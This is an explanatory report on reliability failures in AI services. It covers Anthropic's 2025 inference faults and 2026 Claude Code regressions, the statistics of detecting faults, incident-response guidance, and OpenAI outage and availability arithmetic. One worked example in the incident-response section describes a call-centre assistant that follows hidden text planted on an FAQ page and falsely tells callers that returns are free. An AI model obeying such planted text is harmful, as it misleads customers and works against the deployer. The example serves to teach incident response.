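In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in the software that runs the models.

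| Fault | Began | Noticed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Users complained from early August; investigation from late August | Fix released 4 September, on Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | By 28 August in Opus 4.1, by 2 September in Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Likeliest word dropped | 25 or 26 August | By 4 September in Haiku 3.5, later in Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

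The routing fault sent some ordinary-length Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens, where they got worse answers. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to the load balancer, the software that spreads requests across servers, unintentionally misrouted more requests. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing.

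The corruption fault came from a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips, which occasionally made the system likely to pick tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain an obvious syntax error.

Anthropic had noticed part of this problem early. In a status notice that IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) dates to 29 August, the company said that a new release had degraded some Opus 4.1 answers and that it had reversed the release for that model. Willison (2025) reported that the degradation lasted 56.5 hours. The dates match those of the corruption fault, which continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days. When a team reverses a change on one model, it should check every other model that received the same change.

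The third fault came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. To save time, Anthropic's system used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, since small mistakes among the unlikely ones would hardly matter. When the system processed certain numbers of requests together, however, the compiled program sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most likely token. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" could disappear from the list, and the system would have to choose from the remaining tokens.

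An earlier workaround had been hiding this fault. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that rounding could also make the most likely token disappear. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 41.20% and 41.15% differ in 32 bits but round to the same value in the 16-bit format, so two steps could rank different tokens first. Anthropic added a workaround, then in August 2025 fixed the rounding problem itself and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault. The same prompt could then work on one attempt and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It later switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

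### Why an average hides a fault

Suppose that 5% of answers are bad when everything works and 25% are bad on the wrong servers. (These rates are invented, since Anthropic didn't publish any.) If a share s of traffic goes to the wrong servers, the overall rate is

overall rate = 5% + s × (25% − 5%)

If a fault affects 0.8% of traffic and gives those users five times as many bad answers as before, the overall rate of bad answers rises only from 5% to 5.16%. If the same fault affects 16% of traffic, the overall rate reaches 8.2%.

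By the formula in the previous section, a team would have to grade about 295,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it to detect the smaller rise, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of success. Detecting the rise to 8.2% would take about 940 from each period. Grading a modest sample could therefore have caught the routing fault at its worst, but probably not during its first three weeks.

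Test questions sent through the live service would have had the same problem. Of 500 questions, about four would have reached the wrong servers, and at these rates those four would have added less than one failure on average.

### Splitting the results

The fault becomes obvious when the team looks at each type of server separately. For 100,000 requests, the results would be:

| Server type | Requests | Bad answers | Rate |
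|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99,200 | 4,960 | 5% |
| Long-input | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| All | 100,000 | 5,160 | 5.16% |

About 50 graded answers from each type of server would be enough to detect this difference. The team has to sample each type separately, because 50 answers taken at random from all traffic would usually include none from the long-input servers.

Checking more groups produces more false alarms, just as checking more measures before a release does. A stricter limit corrects for this, but with 100 groups it raises the requirement to roughly 110 answers per group, or 11,000 in total. That is still less than a fiftieth of the 590,000 needed to find the same fault in the overall average.

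The right way to split the results depends on the fault. Once the long-input servers also handle the long requests they were built for, good results on those requests could hide bad results on short ones, so the team would need to split by both server type and request length. For the corruption fault, the useful split was by hardware, because Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and the fault occurred only on its own TPU servers.

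Comparing answers by software version helps separate overlapping changes. Anthropic introduced the corruption and compiler faults within about a day of each other, when the routing fault was already present. A comparison of answers before and after 25 August would have mixed the effects of all three. If the team compares servers running the new release with servers still running the old one during the same hours, a change in users' questions or in the load affects both groups.

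Splitting results by customer reveals faults that keep affecting the same people. At the invented rates, a customer who sends 40 requests would get about two bad answers on standard servers and about ten on the wrong ones. A customer on standard servers would get ten or more only about once in 50,000 cases. Because sticky routing kept sending customers to the same servers, some would have stood out even while the overall average barely moved.

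### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the new version, and tests it on a small canary group. It says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary even when nothing has changed. If a score normally moves up and down by two points, a fault that lowers it by one point looks like normal variation.

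Claude's ability to recover from mistakes also hid the faults. If a wrong token puts an error into code, the model may correct it a few lines later, and a test that checks only whether the finished program works will pass. The user has still seen a strange mistake and perhaps waited longer for the result. An evaluation that also counted corrections, or compared token probabilities on different servers, would be more likely to detect the fault.

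The complaints were confusing too, because each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes were routine. With a list of all recent changes, including ones that nobody expected to affect quality, the investigators would have had an obvious cause to check.

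Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and said it would test quality continuously on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release. That check will catch another case of stray Thai in an English answer, but not a misrouted request. Live tests can catch more kinds of fault, though they need to reach every type of server often enough to reveal a difference. They also can't rule out faults elsewhere in a product, and Claude Code had further regressions (changes that make working features worse) in 2026.

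### Complaints as evidence

In its status log *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the faults. The total number of complaints would have been much less useful. If every bad answer were equally likely to draw a complaint, a fault in 0.8% of traffic would increase complaints by only about 3% at the rates used above. But if each complaint included a record of the server involved, the team would see that 0.8% of requests had produced 3.9% of the complaints.

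OpenAI took this approach a few weeks later, when users complained that its coding agent Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use of the product nor its main product measures showed a problem. OpenAI changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It also moved all employees onto the setup that customers used. The team tested each type of hardware separately, found that some older machines performed slightly worse, and removed them. It also found a fault that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions and made the model switch languages mid-answer.

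The investigation found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Part of the problem was that Codex summarises a conversation when it runs out of room, and repeated summaries made it less accurate. The share of sessions with such summaries had grown over time. The users were right that something had changed. Many complaints that a model has become worse may have several small causes, including changes in how people use it.

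OpenAI's investigation also missed a fault. Fitch, a Codex user, reports in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that versions released from 1 October 2025 removed settings that some users' programs needed to find fast mathematical software or graphics chips. The programs still ran, but one test took 11 times as long. The code responsible ran before any logging started, so OpenAI's diagnostic tools had no record of it. Fitch traced the cause and reported it with a reproducible test on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. The report was so useful because the test let engineers confirm the fault without guessing what the user meant by "slow".

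### Privacy and the speed of diagnosis

Anthropic says its privacy rules made the investigation harder. These rules limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't simply look through recent bad answers for examples.

These limits protect users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and confidential work, and most of them are unaffected by any given fault. If engineers could read any conversation whenever they suspected a problem, many more people would be exposed to leaks and misuse. But slow diagnosis also harms users, and the routing fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic released a fix.

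In this case, better technical records would probably have saved more time than wider access to conversations. The server type and length of each request would have revealed the routing fault without any of the text. A program could have counted unexpected Thai or Chinese characters without showing anyone the answers. The compiler fault is the best argument for access, because engineers needed examples to reproduce it. But even the full text would have helped only to a limited extent, because the same prompt could work on the next attempt.

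Faults of meaning, such as flattery or bad medical advice, do not show up in a record of server types, so a person or a model has to read the answers. An automatic grader can read them and report only totals, but Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Totals for large groups reveal little about anyone, while totals for narrow groups make it easier both to find a fault and to identify a person. They also warn that timestamps and details of activity can help an outsider identify a user even without a name. Splitting results by customer, which exposes sticky routing, is therefore one of the more intrusive ways to group them.

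A team can start with technical records and automatic checks, then read conversations that users choose to submit. It can reserve access to other conversations for when it suspects serious harm, with a time limit and a log of who read what. Relying on submitted conversations alone would miss many faults, because users rarely report a wrong answer that they believe.

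## What happens, step by step, once something has gone wrong?

Once a team notices a fault, it usually has to limit the harm before it understands the cause. Most guidance on how to do this comes from computer security. The US standards agency NIST published its latest guidance in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). *Deployment Corrections* (2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had already adapted NIST's older guide to AI models. A third source is the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026).

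### The sequence

Together, these guides cover ten steps. In one of the Japanese institute's example scenarios, a call centre's AI assistant answers from an FAQ page, and hidden text on that page makes it tell callers that all returns are free.

1. Prepare. The company writes down which faults should trigger a response, who will respond, and which decisions each person can make alone. IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, from an association of privacy professionals, recommends settling in advance who can order a halt. The call centre also needs a fallback, such as staff who can answer questions about returns.
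2. Detect. Staff check that the first complaints describe a real fault, and declare an incident if it meets the agreed criteria. They ask the assistant about returns several times, because one correct answer wouldn't rule the fault out.
3. Grade the severity. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, and recommend ranking them by scope, likely impact, urgency and available resources. Microsoft's security team adds that for AI it matters especially who is affected and how, since a wrong answer about medicine is worse than a wrong answer about trivia. A false promise of free returns can cost money on every call, so it comes before a fault that makes answers too long.
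4. Put one person in charge. This person gathers advice from specialists and makes the decisions, and doesn't have to be the best engineer in the room. Otherwise everyone may assume that somebody else has switched the assistant off.
5. Contain the harm. The team stops the assistant from answering questions about returns and sends those calls to staff.
6. Preserve the evidence. The team saves the altered page, the wrong answers, and the versions of the model and prompt that produced them. Restoring yesterday's page without copying today's would destroy the best clue.
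7. Find the cause. The Japanese institute recommends recording the sources and prompt behind every answer, which would let investigators trace the false promise to one page. They also need to learn how the hidden text got there and why no check caught it.
8. Repair. The team removes the text, closes the gap that let it in, and repeats the tests. It then keeps watching, because a system whose answers vary can pass a test and still be faulty. Somebody with the authority to do so decides when the assistant can discuss returns again.
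9. Inform users. *Deployment Corrections* recommends contacting safety-critical customers first and considering refunds or other remedies. Callers who heard that returns were free need to know whether the company will honour the promise.
10. Review. The team writes a postmortem and changes its plan, tests or product accordingly.

Several steps overlap. Microsoft's responders investigate while still containing the harm. The team has to save evidence before a repair overwrites it, and customers need a first notice long before anyone knows the cause.

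### Where the guidance differs

NIST's 2012 guide divided incident response into a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The 2025 edition replaced the cycle with six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In that edition, Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents used to be rare and usually ended within a day or two, while recovery now often takes weeks or months. They therefore recommend sharing lessons as soon as somebody learns them instead of saving them for a final review.

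The Japan AI Safety Institute still uses the four phases and mistakenly credits them to NIST's 2025 edition, which presents them as the previous model. This matters little, because NIST lets organisations use whichever model suits them. The definition of an incident matters more. NIST's definition covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and breaches of law or security policy. A new default setting that makes a coding assistant careless hardly fits, so a company that copied this definition might never declare it an incident.

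*Deployment Corrections* also describes four stages (preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up), but it is aimed at catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. For ordinary products, its most useful addition is a detailed list of ways to restrict a model without withdrawing it. For example, a provider can limit how many requests each customer sends while exempting emergency services.

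The Japanese guide focuses on the two middle phases and assesses a company on two abilities. *Observability* is how well staff can see what the system is doing and on what basis. *Controllability* is how well they can stop or change it. A company with control but little observability tends to shut down more of the system than necessary. If the call centre can't tell which page caused the false promise, it may have to switch off the whole assistant.

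The guides also differ on how much to automate. The Japanese institute envisages an AI system that diagnoses incidents and chooses the containment measures itself. *Deployment Corrections* would automate responses where people are too slow, but warns that false alarms could take a model offline unnecessarily. It suggests a low threshold for mild measures and a high threshold for drastic ones. This seems the better rule for now, since mistakenly disabling one tool does far less harm than mistakenly shutting down the model.

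### Means of containment

The table compares six ways to contain a fault. The speeds are rough estimates and assume that the team has prepared.

| Means | Speed | Side effects | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch (an added or changed instruction) | Minutes to hours | May change unrelated answers, and the model may not always follow it | Easy: remove the instruction |
| Rollback | Minutes for a setting, up to a day or more for a widely used model | Loses later improvements and may bring back old faults | Easy if the team keeps the newer version |
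| Other model | Minutes with a tested substitute, otherwise days | Different behaviour, cost and input limits | Easy, though some conversations will span two models |
| Disabled feature or tool | Minutes if a switch exists | Users lose the feature, and other features may depend on it | Easy |
| Human takeover | Minutes if trained staff are on duty | Queues and high costs | Easy, but staff can't keep it up for long |
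| Shutdown | Minutes | Everyone loses the service, including users the fault never touched | Easy to restart, harder to win back customers |

None of these measures undoes what the system has already done, such as paying a refund or sending an email.

The best choice is usually the narrowest measure that covers the whole fault. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the example of Google, which paused only Gemini's generation of images of people after a fault in February 2024. A team can also use a fast measure to gain time for a slower one, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt the night before it began the rollback. Microsoft similarly aims to reduce active harm within the first hour, then extends its protections to related cases over the next 24 hours before repairing the source of the fault.

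Human takeover works best for a small part of the traffic. Suppose the call centre's assistant handles 5,000 calls a day and a person needs six minutes for each. Taking over every call would require 500 hours of work a day, or about 70 people on seven-hour shifts. If one call in ten concerns returns, about seven people could handle those.

Temporary measures need an end date. Nelson and colleagues distinguish between emergency workarounds, which the team must remove within hours, temporary ones, which can stay for up to two weeks, and permanent solutions. Workarounds that stay longer can hide other faults. For example, one that Anthropic added in December 2024 concealed a compiler fault for eight months.

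Shutting down a model gets harder as more customers build on it. *Deployment Corrections* points out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. The paper warns that companies may hesitate more once a shutdown would break their customers' applications, and recommends that contracts include the right to restrict a model.

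The provider and the deployer can also take different measures. A retailer can disable its own refund tool, but only the provider can change the model behind it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of experts in which response plans suited to such supply chains ranked third for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities.

### When rollback is difficult

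To return to an earlier version, a team needs the old model, servers that can run it, and the prompt and harness that worked with it. Anthropic, for example, spent weeks adapting Claude Code to Opus 4.7 before that model's release, and those adaptations might not suit an older one. An older model may also accept only shorter inputs, so requests written for its successor would fail if they are too long for it.

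These problems get worse once a provider has retired the old model. The provider may have reassigned the servers to other models and stopped testing the old one against current tools. A deployer that reaches the model over the internet can't bring it back, so it needs a tested substitute. An old version may be flawed too, as OpenAI found when the version of GPT-4o it restored was also too flattering.

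If the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) are public, the provider can't recall them. It can release a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but anyone with a copy of the old version can keep running it. Tech Policy Press (2024) concludes that containment tools barely work for such models, if at all. However, public weights can make rollback easier for a deployer, because a company that keeps its own copy of a model can return to it even after the provider stops offering it.

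### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's Claude Code had three faults in seven weeks, which the company described on 23 April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. All three were in the product around the model. They also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not customers who called the models directly from their own software.

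The first was a deliberate change. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster, so on 4 March the company made medium the default and announced it in a pop-up. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company made high effort the default again.

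The second fault came from an attempt to save processing. An agent resends the conversation with each request, and Anthropic stores recently processed conversations to avoid processing them again. After an hour without activity, the stored copy was gone, and the next request required processing the whole conversation again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, explained that this could use up much of a customer's allowance if the conversation was very long. To reduce this processing, Anthropic released a change on 26 March that would delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour.

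Instead, the software deleted it on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. Claude still had a record that it had edited a file, but not of why. It lost track of earlier work, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so the stored copies no longer matched. Anthropic believes this is why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

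The third fault was a length limit in the system prompt. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to write a lot. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic removed it on 20 April after finding that it had made Claude worse at coding.

### How overlapping changes hid one another

The changes affected different people. Lower effort affected users who kept the default, the deletion of reasoning affected sessions that had been idle for an hour, and the length limit applied to Opus 4.7 and two older models. Anthropic says the combined result looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

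A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose 10% of sessions go badly when everything works, and lower effort and the length limit each add three percentage points. Suppose the deletion fault adds 20 points, but only in the 15% of sessions that have been idle, so it also adds three points overall. (These rates are invented, since Anthropic published none.)

| Period in 2026 | Faults present | Bad sessions |
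|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower effort | 13% |
| 26 March to 7 April | Lower effort and deleted reasoning | 16% |
| 7 to 10 April | Deleted reasoning | 13% |
| 10 to 16 April | None of the three | 10% |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limit | 13% |

An engineer who compared mid-March with 8 April would find the same rate and might conclude that restoring high effort had achieved nothing. But three periods have the same rate for three different reasons. Separating sessions by effort setting and idle time would have revealed much more.

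Some complaints already described problems that a change to the default effort level couldn't explain. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, Fortune, 14 April 2026) cites a research manager at Microsoft who described two weeks of sloppy, repetitive work from Claude Code with effort set to the maximum.

Anthropic also had trouble reproducing the deletion fault. An experiment running only on its internal servers made this harder, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test, and employees had used it without catching the fault. A test that begins with a fresh session would never reach the hour of inactivity that triggered the fault. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm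 the cause.

Afterwards, the company gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the error when it was given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 missed it. This test covered only one known fault and didn't measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks without finding a decline. During the investigation, it used a broader set of evaluations and *ablation*, which means removing one part of a system to measure that part's effect. The team runs the evaluations with the full system prompt, removes a line, and runs them again. If the score rises, the line was lowering it. In one evaluation, the length limit lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

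Anthropic doesn't disclose the number of tasks or whether 3% means percentage points. A drop in one of many evaluations could be chance, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Removing the line was sensible even though the evidence was uncertain, because the change was easy to reverse and its main downside was longer answers.

Detecting small effects through ablation takes many runs. By the calculation given earlier, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% requires about 1,400 shared test cases per comparison. For a 20-line prompt, a team must test the full version and 20 versions that each omit one line, or about 29,000 runs for each model. Removing one line at a time can also miss harm that several lines cause together. If two lines both tell the model to be brief, the model may stay just as brief when either one is removed. Anthropic says that the length limit caused harm in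 combination with other prompt changes, so teams also need to test some lines in groups.

### What users heard, and when

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but says it couldn't at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Many users felt the company was dismissing them.

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. According to InfoQ, Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it to editing straight away. The analysis depended on old session logs, and a Hacker News commenter who claimed to have written it warned that Claude Code deletes these logs after a few weeks by default, so most users could compare Claude's behaviour only from memory.

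Cherny replied in the same discussion around 6 April, as bcherny. He thanked the author and said that a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users had probably distorted the analysis. He added that anyone who wanted deeper reasoning could raise the effort setting, and that Anthropic had announced the lower default in a pop-up. One user answered that he hadn't known about the lower default until the quality of his results collapsed, and that he had lost about a day's work. When another user described problems even at high effort, Cherny asked for reports so that the team could check whether there was a fault or only normal variation.

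The deletion fault had been live for 11 days by then. Cherny may not have known about it, and asking for traceable reports was the right step. But many readers would have concluded that they only needed to change a setting. A notice that Anthropic was investigating a possible fault in long sessions would have been more useful, even if it gave no cause. According to the company's later description, users could have stopped the repeated deletion by starting a new session, but nobody could tell them that at the time.

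Anthropic's answers in mid-April are harder to defend. In Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published on 16 April, the company answered questions about the complaints by pointing to Cherny's 6 March post about the effort setting. Anthropic had reversed that default nine days before the article appeared and fixed the deletion fault six days before. Axios also mentioned the theory that users were getting used to Claude and noticing more of its flaws. That may explain some complaints, but Anthropic's own findings rule it out as a full explanation.

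The postmortem came a week later. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that some users said they felt "gaslit". Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, was glad that Anthropic was addressing the problem but called a month's delay "crummy". Anthropic rejected the charge that it lacked transparency and told Fortune that it had fully documented the technical causes.

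Anthropic did announce the lower default, and it could not explain a fault before finding it. But it took 13 days to tell users about a fault it had already fixed. Its assurance that it never intentionally degrades its models also covers less than it seems to, because Anthropic left the model unchanged but knowingly chose a default that produced slightly worse results.

Many users suspected that the real motive was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied this, although it acknowledged to Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure. The available evidence can't show which motive was the real one, because less reasoning both makes the product faster and saves computing power.

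Outside measurements don't show how large the decline was either. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures compare different models and are almost the same. Kennedy's team reported a 47% drop in code quality, but the article doesn't explain how the team calculated it.

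### What a good postmortem contains

A good postmortem lets readers work out whether the fault affected them and whether it is likely to return. Nelson and colleagues recommend recording the incident, the response, the recovery and the lessons. *Deployment Corrections* adds the root cause and why earlier risk checks missed it, and suggests asking outsiders to check the account. Each promised change also needs an owner and a deadline, so that people can tell whether the company has made it.

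Postmortems are usually *blameless*, which means their purpose is to find failures, not to punish anyone. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that this makes the people closest to an incident more honest about what happened. A blameless postmortem should still describe bad decisions, including decisions about what to tell the public.

| Element | Anthropic's account |
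|---|---|
| What happened | Good: dates, affected products and models, and an explanation of each change |
| Scale of the harm | Weak: no share of users or sessions, and a single figure for lost quality |
| Why checks missed it | Good: names the tests and the experiments that interfered |
| Response | Partial: gives the dates of repairs, but doesn't discuss the company's public replies |
| Remedy | Some: reset usage limits for all subscribers on 23 April |
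| Promised changes | Specific, but without owners or deadlines |

The most serious technical gap is the lack of figures on how widespread the 2026 faults were. In its postmortem on the August 2025 faults, Anthropic disclosed how many requests went to the wrong servers and what share of Claude Code users were affected. Without similar figures, a company that used Claude Code in March 2026 can't judge how much of its code to review.

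The postmortem may also be incomplete. Laurenzo dated a large fall in reasoning to late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny's reply mentioned that on 9 February Claude Code had begun letting the model set how long it reasons, but the postmortem doesn't discuss that change. InfoQ argues that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match Anthropic's three causes, but Laurenzo's analysis appeared ten days before one of them, the length limit, was introduced. InfoQ also reports two complaints that the postmortem doesn't resolve. Users said that Claude Code passed work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and one claimed to have found brevity instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. Anthropic could have settled the second complaint by publishing the prompt from before and after the change.

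Anthropic promised to have more employees use the exact public version of Claude Code. Whenever it changes the system prompt, it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model, and it will continue testing individual lines of the prompt. Changes that might make Claude less intelligent will get a longer trial period and a gradual release, according to the company's commitments. Anthropic also opened an account on X, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions.

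The prompt tests directly address the third fault, and the gradual releases address the first. The second could get past the checks again. Anthropic regarded the deletion of old reasoning as an efficiency improvement, so the stricter process would apply only if somebody recognised that the change could affect quality. A test that resumes a session after an hour would address this fault more directly, but the published list doesn't include one. The list also doesn't set a deadline for telling users that the company is investigating a fault, although the delay was one of their main complaints.

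## What keeps an AI service running when its infrastructure fails?

Claude Code kept running throughout its faults in spring 2026, but its work got worse. In an outage, by contrast, users get no answer, often because an ordinary component such as a login database has failed. *Availability* is the share of time, or of requests, in which a service responds as it should.

### Counting minutes and counting requests

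A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a service with 99.9% availability can be down for 43.2 of them. Google's *Availability Table* lists 7.2 hours of downtime a month at 99% and 4.32 minutes at 99.99%. If a service is down and an engineer takes five minutes to respond to the alert, the service has already missed the 99.99% target.

Large services seldom fail for everyone at once. Google's *Embracing Risk* therefore defines availability as the share of requests that succeed.

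A service can miss its availability target when measured by minutes of downtime but meet it when measured by failed requests. Suppose a service averages 1,000 requests a minute and has a single one-hour outage in a 30-day month. Measured by minutes, its availability is 99.86%, which misses a 99.9% target. If traffic during the outage is 2,000 requests a minute and 30% of them fail, the service loses 36,000 of the month's 43.2 million requests. Measured by requests, its availability is 99.92%, which meets the target. If every request fails during that hour, the figure drops to 99.72%, which misses it.

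Published uptime figures also depend on what the provider groups together. OpenAI's status page has shown ChatGPT as a whole at 99.26%, lower than any of its 16 components, which include conversations (99.95%) and login (99.93%). The components' shortfalls from 100% add up to about 0.80 percentage points, close to ChatGPT's 0.74. This could be because OpenAI counts ChatGPT as down whenever any component is down, and the components mostly failed at different times. OpenAI warns that the figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so a deployer needs to count its own failed requests.

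### The login overload of 20 April

Before ChatGPT can answer, other software has to route the request and check who sent it. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article on Google's practice, calls a component a critical dependency if its failure makes the whole service fail. Five independent critical dependencies with 99.9% availability each limit the service to about 99.5%. The article's rule of thumb is that each dependency needs one more nine than the service, such as 99.99% availability for a 99.9% service.

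On 20 April 2026, some users couldn't use ChatGPT properly for an hour and 42 minutes. OpenAI (2026) traced the outage to the system that authorises requests. A temporary fault behind it revealed that it had too little spare capacity, and automatic retries, caching and routing then added to the load. Some users also had to log in again, apparently because the software started a new login when a server was unavailable. These logins put more load on the already overloaded systems.

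Retries usually hide brief faults, but in an overload they multiply the traffic. Suppose 1,000 people a second try to log in to a service that can normally handle 1,200, and a fault reduces its capacity to 800. The software retries each failed attempt up to three times. If f is the share of attempts that fail, a person is locked out only when all four attempts fail, so

f⁴ = 200 / 1,000 = 0.2, which gives f ≈ 0.67

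The average number of attempts per person is 1 + f + f² + f³, or about 2.4. The service now receives 2,400 attempts a second but still admits only 800 people. When the fault ends, capacity returns to 1,200 a second, which is half the number of attempts arriving. If the service spends time on attempts whose senders have already given up, the overload can outlast the fault.

A *retry budget* keeps retries from overloading the service by limiting them to, say, 10% of new requests. With 1,000 new requests a second, the service would receive at most 1,100 attempts a second, which it could handle as soon as the fault ended. The software should also wait longer after each failure before retrying, with some random variation so that the retries don't all arrive together.

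*Load shedding* means rejecting some requests immediately so that the rest succeed. In this example, the service would turn away 200 people a second and serve the other 800. OpenAI's *Issues with new sign ups* describes a similar step in spring 2025, when the company temporarily restricted access in some regions because demand for a new feature had overloaded its account services. After the April 2026 outage, OpenAI promised better load shedding, better retry behaviour and more spare capacity.

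### Lost database capacity on 19 July

On 19 July, a regional copy of a database behind OpenAI's identity service became unavailable during cloud maintenance. OpenAI (2026) reports that the remaining copies in the region couldn't handle the full load. As database requests failed, the cache of stored results became less effective, which sent even more requests to the database. ilert's *Postmortem Library* (2026) recommends monitoring caches for this kind of decline as an early warning.

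Enough spare capacity would have prevented the outage. If three copies share the work equally, each can use at most two thirds of its capacity so that the other two can take over when one fails. With two copies, the limit is half. Spare capacity is expensive because the company pays for machines that are partly idle on most days.

OpenAI had a similar problem before 2026. Its *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an outage in which maintenance disabled two database copies at once and up to 75% of ChatGPT requests failed. The page dates the outage to 21 November but gives no year, so readers could mistake it for a recent event. OpenAI promised to keep enough standby capacity during future maintenance. In July 2026, either that work didn't cover the identity database or the safeguard was no longer sufficient.

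*Regional failover* moves traffic to data centres elsewhere when one region fails. On 19 July, OpenAI's automatic failover didn't move enough traffic, and protective controls began rejecting requests. Engineers started moving traffic by hand 38 minutes after the outage began, and the service recovered 19 minutes later. If automatic failover had started after five minutes and recovery had still taken 19, the outage would have lasted 24 minutes instead of 57. The 38 minutes before engineers began moving traffic used up most of the downtime that a 99.9% availability target allows in a month.

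Moving traffic can also cause an outage. On 14 July, a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to too few machines, and service took about 40 minutes to restore (OpenAI, 2026). Failover therefore needs limits on how much traffic can move at once, and the receiving region needs enough spare capacity to handle it.

### Logins and configuration

The outage of 21 July affected people trying to log in. According to OpenAI (2026), unintended maintenance by an infrastructure provider reduced the identity database's backup capacity. The provider then restarted the database twice, interrupting logins for 22 minutes and later for 10. People who had already signed in could keep using ChatGPT. The outage didn't directly affect *inference* (running the model to produce answers) or answers delivered through the API, which lets other companies' software call the models.

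Counting requests can understate this kind of outage. Suppose one request in 50 is a login and every login fails for those 32 minutes. At constant traffic, this lowers July's availability by only about 0.0014 percentage points. But people who can't log in also can't send their questions, and those unsent questions aren't counted as failed requests.

OpenAI (2026) reports that a configuration update on 25 July changed how requests reached an internal service, but the version in use was incompatible with the change. The service could no longer retrieve essential user data, so authentication and other functions failed for 51 minutes, until engineers rolled back the update. They had also tried to block the update from being reinstalled, but a bug in the deployment system made the block ineffective. An automated deployment reinstalled it, causing another 34 minutes of failures. After a rollback,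 then, a team has to check that its automated tools can't repeat the change.

Users saw errors whose internal label ended in "circuit_open", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). This suggests a *circuit breaker* was active. A circuit breaker stops calls to a component that keeps failing, then lets a few through to test whether it has recovered. On 20 April, a circuit breaker could have kept repeated calls from reaching the overloaded login system. On 25 July, it could stop the fault from tying up other services, but only a rollback could restore the missing data.

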